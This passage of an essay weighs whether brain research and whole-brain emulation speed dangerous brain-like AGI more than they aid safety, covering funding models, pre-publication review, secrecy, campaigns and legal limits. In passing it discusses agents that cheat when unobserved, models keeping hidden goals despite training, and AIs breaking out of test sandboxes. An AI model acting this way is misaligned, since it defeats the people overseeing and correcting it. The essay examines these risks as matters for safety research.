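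The sceptical memo takes roughly this last position. It estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100 chips and cost $40,000 an hour, while working at most about five times as fast as a person. It cites a guess by Max Schons, who studies brain emulation, that the first human emulation might arrive in the late 2040s or decades later. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that only a few hundred researchers worldwide work on the problem. The memo calculates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring AGI only about a day closer and do little for safety.

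The one-day figure rests on the assumption that neuroscience contributes little to AI progress. That assumption fits the recent history of language models, but Byrnes disputes it. If a single discovery about the cortex could lead to superintelligence, an average over many ordinary discoveries would greatly understate the risk. The memo's hardware estimates also partly support the essay's argument. If a faithful emulation of a person needs 20,000 data-centre chips and the bare algorithm needs anything like the single gaming card that Byrnes imagines, a developer with both would have an overwhelming reason to run the algorithm.

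It may also be hard to tell when an emulation is good enough. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means. According to the memo, antidepressants and lost sleep already change how people feel and learn. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave like someone who had taken a drug for years, and short tests might not reveal the problem.

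However, the memo's author expects any insights about reward circuits to become available long before a finished emulation. A project that stopped after mapping the hypothalamus might therefore still help safety, despite having solved far less than 95% of emulation. This makes the 5%-to-95% argument strong against projects that need the cortex's learning rules to succeed, but weak against those that work on drives. The essay's author concedes that some connectomics may be an exception, but says funders have often failed to foresee which projects would be harmful.

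### Whether brain scientists should stay out of alignment

The worry applies to people as well as projects. The tentative LessWrong post on whether neuroscience is a danger to AI safety was about "brain enthusiasts", its name for people with a background in neuroscience or cognitive science. Its writer was preparing an article on what they could contribute to AI safety and came across the argument that they should study the brain in case AGI resembles it. The writer worried that this would backfire because capability researchers outnumber safety researchers, and asked whether brain enthusiasts should stop translating findings about the brain for AI researchers.

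A commenter disagreed, arguing that if AGI is likely to be brain-like, safety researchers should study the possibility before mainstream AI researchers take it seriously. They could tell other safety researchers about a discovery without publicising it, although the commenter thought this would work better for theory than for practical methods. They could also assume that future AI will have a certain design and work on making it safe, without explaining how to build it or why it would be powerful.

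Much of Byrnes's work shows that this last suggestion is feasible. His argument that agents will cheat when they expect to get away with it requires a planner, a value function and a reward function, but not the cortex's algorithm. A researcher can therefore study which reward functions would prevent the cheating without specifying how the planner works. The method has limits, because somebody eventually has to test the answer on a working agent. A respected neuroscientist can also give information away just by assuming a particular design, since developers then learn which designs to investigate.

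Good intentions are not enough to make research help safety. Byrnes describes a researcher who left academic work on a new kind of AI for MATS, a training programme in AI safety, and then returned to the same work at a non-profit supposedly focused on safety. Byrnes believes the man sincerely wants to make AI safer but is only bringing AGI closer. This is a reason to judge brain scientists by the problem they choose. Someone who knows the hypothalamus well has rare skills that alignment needs, and would waste them by staying out of alignment research.

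The table lists wiring maps separately from emulation because a map can help researchers understand drives even if nobody ever emulates a person. The last column is a judgement about which benefit would probably arrive first.

| Research | What a capability developer would gain | What a safety researcher would gain | Likely first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and planning algorithms | The missing core of brain-like AI | Realistic agents to test | Capability |
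| Innate drives | Little, except from drives such as curiosity | Candidate reward functions for compassion | Safety |
| Training on brain recordings | Somewhat better performance | Perception that is harder to fool | Capability, by a little |
| Inspecting AI | Help with finding faults | Ways to detect bad motives | Safety |
| Wiring maps | Some clues about the cortex, more if maps become cheap | A guide to the circuits behind drives | Safety, if deep structures come first |
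| Whole brain emulation | Usable algorithms from partial success | Trustworthy digital people, if it is completed | Capability |
| Brain-like chips | Lower energy costs | Almost nothing | Capability, but small |

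## What follows for funding and publication

A funder deciding whether to fund a project has to judge both whether it will help safety or capability first and how much extra danger a given amount of extra safety is worth. A small model of a single project shows what that decision depends on.

### A model of one project

Let B be the chance that brain-like AI arrives within some period, say the next 25 years, and S the chance that a working safety design is ready for it. Assume that brain-like AI without such a design ends in catastrophe. If brain-like AI doesn't arrive, AI stays with language models, and L is the risk of catastrophe from those. The total risk is

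B(1 − S) + (1 − B)L

A project that raises B moves probability from a future where the risk is L to one where it is 1 − S, so it adds risk only if 1 − S is greater than L. Suppose someone thinks language models have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and a safety design for brain-like AI is 70% likely to be ready. That person should welcome brain-like AI, because each percentage point added to B removes 0.2 percentage points of risk. Someone who trusts language models more, or doubts that a safety design will be ready, may reach the opposite conclusion.

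Now suppose that S is 0.2 and L is 0.1. Each point added to B then adds 0.7 points of risk, and a project can make up for this only by raising S. If the project raises B by b, it breaks even when it raises S by

b(1 − S − L) ÷ (B + b)

The table uses invented values of B and a project that raises B by one point.

| B before the project | Total risk before the project | Rise in S needed to break even |
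|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 6.4 points |
| 30% | 31% | 2.3 points |
| 60% | 52% | 1.1 points |
| 90% | 73% | 0.8 points |

The required rise in S gets smaller as B grows, because a safety design for brain-like AI is useful only if brain-like AI arrives. A project that raises B by one point and S by 1.5 points adds about 0.2 points of risk if B was 30%, but removes about 0.7 points if B was 90%. So if two funders agree on what the project would discover, but one puts B at 30% and the other at 90%, the first should refuse the grant and the second should make it.

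Believing that brain-like AI is inevitable favours doing the research, which is convenient for people who already want to do it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* questions the argument that good people may as well do dangerous research because others will do it anyway. It argues that well-meaning people in AI safety have already tried this, and that their published work sped up AI without solving alignment. An unusually able group may also get further than the rivals it uses as an excuse. The paper allows one exception, where a company has already found the brain's dangerous algorithms but has not finished turning them into an AI. An emulation project would then have little left to reveal, and trying to finish first could be worthwhile.

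The argument from inevitability can also be self-fulfilling. The chance that someone succeeds might be 90% only because twenty groups are studying the cortex, each because it expects the other nineteen to succeed anyway. The chance would fall substantially if all of them stopped, even though one group stopping alone would barely change it.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not account for when brain-like AI arrives within the period. Suppose a project brings the arrival forward from year 20 to year 15. B stays the same, so the model shows no added risk, but safety researchers lose five years. If their work would have raised S by one point a year, S ends up five points lower, and with B at 90% this adds 4.5 points of risk. Someone who considers brain-like AI inevitable therefore still has a good reason to refuse a project that mainly makes it arrive sooner.

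Byrnes thinks the extra time for alignment research matters far more than anything else that might change if researchers took longer to understand the cortex. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he considers that countries and companies might compete more or less fiercely, that computer security could improve or decline, and that each year brings some chance of an engineered plague.

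The model also assumes that developers will use a safety design if one exists. In the Future of Life Institute's April 2025 podcast interview, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes says that programmers might ignore a good plan in favor of their own idea that doesn't work. Companies running callous, profit-seeking AGIs might also outcompete the careful ones. If developers used a good design only half the time, a project would have to raise S by more than twice as much to break even.

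B, S and L also affect one another. Language models might discover the brain-like design themselves, which would make B depend on progress in language models. Some brain research could lower L, for example by providing better ways to inspect language models. With B at 30%, lowering L by one point removes about 0.7 points of risk, which nearly cancels a one-point rise in B.

Nobody can measure any of these quantities. Byrnes says the most we can hope is that such forecasts do better than chance, though he is optimistic that they can. Two funders can use the model to see why they disagree, but they should not use it to choose between projects whose estimated effects differ by a point or two.

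### Redirecting grants

Foundations and government agencies can change what they fund without prohibiting any research, so changing funding is the easiest option to try. Byrnes wants more funding for studies of how the hypothalamus and brainstem are wired. He says he would gladly trade twenty fMRI papers for one that traces how neurons connect.

A grant could, for example, pay for a test of his theory of laughter. He predicts that a cluster of cells, probably in the hypothalamus, fires when it receives two signals together, one related to bodily arousal and the other to the system that calms the body down. Researchers have already found the brainstem cells that produce the movements of laughter. They could trace the connections back from those cells to the groups that feed into them, and check whether any group behaves as he predicts. AI developers would learn almost nothing from the result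 about how the cortex learns.

He also wants work that involves no neuroscience. He told the Future of Life Institute that people will need secure environments for testing RL agents. A security auditor should check whether an AI could break out of them if it tried, and they should be easy enough that developers will use them. Such a project could raise S while barely affecting B.

Byrnes is unsure how much more neuroscience he needs, but he suspects his rough outline of human social instincts may already be good enough. After writing it, he went back to working on reward functions for AGI. If the outline is good enough, a foundation might do more good by hiring people to work on reward functions than by paying to characterise more groups of cells.

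Moving money towards research on the deep structures would probably do medicine little harm, because the hypothalamus and brainstem are important in obesity and mood disorders. Byrnes mentions a study in which Catherine Dulac and colleagues found cells in the rodent hypothalamus that track loneliness, and guesses that their grant application may have mentioned loneliness and mental health among teenagers. The harm would be to whichever projects lost the money. Research on epilepsy, stroke and dementia often needs detailed knowledge of the cortex, so a funder would do less damage by cutting only projects that aim to extract a learning algorithm for AI. Even then, basic research on how the cortex works would progress more slowly.

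Cutting all brain mapping would do more harm. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who both work on wiring maps, expect AI to find subtle "fingerprints" of neurological and psychiatric diseases in the brain's connections, which could lead to new treatments. Some of those fingerprints may be in the cortex, and nobody can know which ones matter before making the maps.

Funders also can't rely on a project's label. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* would guess that an emulation project is harmful if its founders gave no details, but would want to ask them questions before deciding. Eon, for example, plans to map a brain's wiring and then simulate the brain. Byrnes doubts that the simulation will work, but supports the company because he wants the map. A foundation could offer to pay for the map alone, although the grant might free some of the company's other money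 for the simulation.

Funding for emulation itself may have a very low return. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates the return on investing $100 million before AGI at 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so if the estimate refers to the reduction in existential risk, $100 million would reduce that risk by about three in a million. Most of this benefit depends on a global moratorium on AI that lasts long enough for emulation to mature.

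#### What funders say they want

Several organisations already give AI safety as a reason for funding brain research. Foresight Institute, which, like Mineault and colleagues, treats the brain as a model for safe AI, expects projects to show a clear path towards AI that is safer and easier to interpret. That requirement is sensible, but it covers only S. A project can meet it and still raise B by enough to outweigh the gain in S.

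Foresight also wants "lo-fi" emulations, which would reproduce human-like thinking without copying the brain's full structure. These sound much like the partial emulations that the emulation essay describes as harmful. Foresight's description covers designs that would differ in how dangerous they are. A network that learned to imitate recordings of a person would resemble a language model in the way that matters most to Byrnes, but one that used the cortex's own learning rule could be the first step towards the agent he fears.

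The Amaranth Foundation presents its interest in similar terms. In a talk for Devcon, a conference for Ethereum blockchain developers, Mineault connected NeuroAI with "d/acc", a movement to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, and argued that NeuroAI could help create them. A better map of the brain's reward circuits might favour defence, but a better learning algorithm would help attackers as much as defenders.

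The Astera Institute has employed Byrnes since about 2022 to work out how to make brain-like AGI safe, while its own laboratory tries to build agents with many of the abilities that worry him. In the model's terms, Astera is trying to raise both S and B. Byrnes's presence may give the engineers building these agents early access to safety ideas, but he has not persuaded the institute to stop trying to build them.

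In a paper for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Marblestone and Payne make the case to policymakers for mapping the brain. They argue that training on people's ratings changes what a model does but seems to leave its hidden goals unchanged, so researchers need to understand how the brain's reward circuits work. It is unclear whether any government has adopted their proposal. The US government's BRAIN Initiative, which began in 2013, has justified its spending mainly by the need to understand and treat brain disorders.

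Neither Foresight's description of its programme nor Mineault's account of Amaranth's work includes a condition requiring grantees to withhold dangerous results. Foresight says it wants early investment in "open" research. Either funder may set stricter terms in private grant agreements, and Astera and government agencies may have their own policies. But a foundation that publicly gives safety as its reason for funding NeuroAI could also publish what its grantees should do if they find something dangerous.

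#### Private money

Grant policy cannot influence companies that don't need grants. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the brain-inspired AI company Flourish raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included Alphabet's investment arm GV and a healthcare fund. Flourish wants to build models that need much less power than language models, and says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain.

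This is an ordinary commercial reason to copy the brain, and investors can find it convincing without having any view about safety. If foundations stopped funding research on the cortex, Flourish could hire some of the scientists who lost their grants. It might then keep their findings secret, which would slow other developers, but it would also have more people working directly on AI. Redirecting grants therefore looks like a better way to raise S than to lower B.

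### Reviewing results before release

Funders, universities and journals could ask someone to check results for danger before publication. In biology, for example, a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* in December 2011 to leave out key details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board changed its recommendation after the researchers revised their papers, and both papers came out in 2012.

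Journals would have less control over AI research, because authors usually post their papers online before any journal has accepted them. Funders or the authors' institutions would have to review the work earlier, and they would need reviewers who could recognise an important step towards the cortex's algorithm. A flu researcher knows that a virus spreading between mammals is dangerous, but a partial theory of one layer of the cortex looks like dozens of earlier theories that led nowhere. The people best able to recognise an important theory would often be those best able to use it.

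Removing the methods from a paper might not stop them from spreading. The emulation essay predicts that knowledge will leak when staff change jobs, and also through what it calls stimulus diffusion, in which people hear that something is possible and work out how to do it. An announcement that a small simulated cortex had learned to use language would be valuable to developers even without technical details.

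Delaying every neuroscience paper for review would seriously burden medicine, since most of those papers have nothing to do with AI. Reviewers could limit the burden by looking only at work that tests a brain-derived learning rule on a computer. They could also ask neuroscientists to leave suggestions for applying their findings to AI out of biological papers. Doctors don't need those suggestions, and AI developers would have to work out the applications themselves. This would probably gain only a little time, but it would be a very small burden.

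### Withholding results

An author can withhold a result without anyone's permission, and Byrnes already does so. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked him what fundamentally limits language models, he said that if AGI developers are working on the wrong thing, he doesn't want to correct them. He added that if his ideas are wrong, there is no reason to broadcast them, and if they are right, they are infohazards (information that is dangerous to spread). He is willing to discuss some of these limits with safety researchers in person. But he publishes his work on social instincts and invites others to join in.

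Byrnes's practice follows the distinction between drives and learning algorithms, but his reason for staying silent is too simple. He is asking other people to act on his conclusions, and if he is wrong, publishing his reasons would let somebody correct him. Commenting on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt accepted that Byrnes might have stronger arguments for a sudden jump to superintelligence that he could not safely share. Outsiders cannot tell whether a hidden argument is strong, so a funder who cancels a project because of one has to trust Byrnes's judgement.

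Secrecy can also deprive safety researchers of useful results. Daniel Tan (2026), in *Writing*, a collection of his posts, guesses that AI companies have a "warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish because it would reveal too much about how they train their models. The emulation essay's author thinks that alignment is too hard for a small, isolated group to solve, so researchers who keep their ideas to themselves will probably fail. Some people in AI safety would still prefer much less publication. They think alignment research needs more years of consecutive work than capabilities research does, so gaining time is worth making collaboration harder.

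A researcher who keeps a discovery secret delays its publication only until someone else makes and publishes it. Byrnes suspects that the brain's algorithm may be more or less the only right one for figuring things out and acting in the world. He compares it to the fast Fourier transform, a method for breaking a signal into its component frequencies that several people invented independently. If he is right, others will probably find the brain's algorithm too, and whoever publishes it will get the credit. A researcher who keeps it secret could therefore give up a Nobel Prize to delay publication by two years.

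Deciding whether to publish gets harder once someone has a working system. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that if word gets out about how such an AI works, there will be no time left to do anything useful. Secrecy, however, would prevent the public from assessing the risk and most alignment researchers from helping. A limited group of trusted outsiders could perhaps examine the system, but somebody would have to choose them and settle the rules beforehand.

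The better a theory of the cortex is, the more patients would lose if it were withheld. Withholding an incorrect theory would deprive them of nothing. A correct one might help explain schizophrenia or show how to restore speech after a stroke, but it would also be the most dangerous to publish.

### Persuading researchers

Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back. In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and laboratories largely complied until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in California the following year. But the biologists could say exactly which experiments they meant, relatively few laboratories could do them, and the pause was short. People who worry about brain-like AI would be asking a scattered group of researchers to give up a goal indefinitely, without being able to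 say which experiment would be dangerous.

Byrnes thinks outreach about the danger of future AI is worthwhile even when it does not focus on language models. He expects it to delay AGI only slightly, but it also brings people into safety research. He is less enthusiastic about approaching the builders of brain-like AI now, because he has no technical plan to offer them. Someone who already believes AGI will be safe is unlikely to change careers because a critic says nobody knows how to make it safe.

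The researchers who do change their minds will tend to be the most careful in the field. If they leave, the people who remain may be quicker to run a risky experiment. Persuading them to move to a related problem, such as how the brain calculates reward, would keep their skills in use and harm science less than persuading them to quit.

#### When campaigns help the wrong people

Byrnes is more worried about public campaigns that treat language models as the whole danger, because they help researchers who are building a more powerful replacement avoid criticism. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that these researchers, who sincerely believe their work makes AI safer, will also convince their friends, colleagues and government regulators.

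A campaign could do harm in this way even if it succeeded. If it made language models unpopular or expensive to develop, investors and talented engineers would look for alternatives. A company promising efficient, adaptable AI without the faults of chatbots would be well placed to attract them. In the model, the campaign might lower L and raise B.

Byrnes also gives the campaigners' best reply. People concerned about AI spent decades warning about a future technology without naming any particular kind, and almost nobody listened. The public, and even most AI experts, began to pay attention only when the warnings were about language models they could see for themselves. A campaign that returns to AGI in general might be more accurate but have no effect. Byrnes is unsure how to respond to this ("yeah, sigh, I dunno").

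Campaigners may be able to keep the public's attention without shielding the researchers he has in mind from criticism. The Future of Life Institute has since promoted a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include AI researchers, faith leaders and actors. It opposes unsafe superintelligence without singling out language models, so a company could not satisfy it by building the same kind of system another way. Campaigners could still use language models as their example, as long as their demands covered any system with the same abilities.

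### Legal limits

A law could stop the open research on toy models that Byrnes expects to lead to AGI only if it controlled what people post on the preprint server arXiv and the code-sharing site GitHub, applied to students with laptops as well as large companies, and was enforced by several countries. Byrnes points out that governments keep nuclear secrets off the internet, but he finds it hard to imagine them ever treating papers about toy AI models the same way, even if that were a good idea.

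He compares such a law to US export restrictions on encryption, which he says "utterly" failed to stop the technology from spreading before a court struck them down as unconstitutional. He is right that the technology spread despite the restrictions. The encryption program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, and its supporters later exported the source code legally by printing it as a book. The legal history is less conclusive than he suggests. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the restrictions violated freedom of speech, but the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the court reached a final decision.

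A ban on publishing an algorithm would face a constitutional challenge in the United States, and a short algorithm is very easy to copy. For brain-like AI, legislators would also have to describe something that nobody has discovered yet. A narrow definition would miss the design that finally worked, while a broad one, such as any agent that learns a model of the world and a value function, would cover ordinary work in robotics. The broad definition could also cover medical research, including computer models of how patients with addiction or depression learn from reward. A broad law would harm basic science more than any other option.

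Limits on computing would work without a definition of the algorithm, but their effectiveness depends on how much computing brain-like AI needs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By Byrnes's estimate, a brain-like system would need at most one five-hundredth of that, so regulators would not notice it. The wasteful first version that Greenblatt imagines would need about thirty times the threshold. If Greenblatt is right, a law written for language models would also cover early brain-like systems, and regulators might have a few years to act before the algorithm needed much less computing.

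Byrnes thinks it would be slightly better for governments to know where the large data centres are and what code they run. He also favours a few legal changes that wouldn't restrict research. For example, governments could announce that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. That would make it easier for a company that discovered a dangerous algorithm to consult its competitors before deciding what to do with it.
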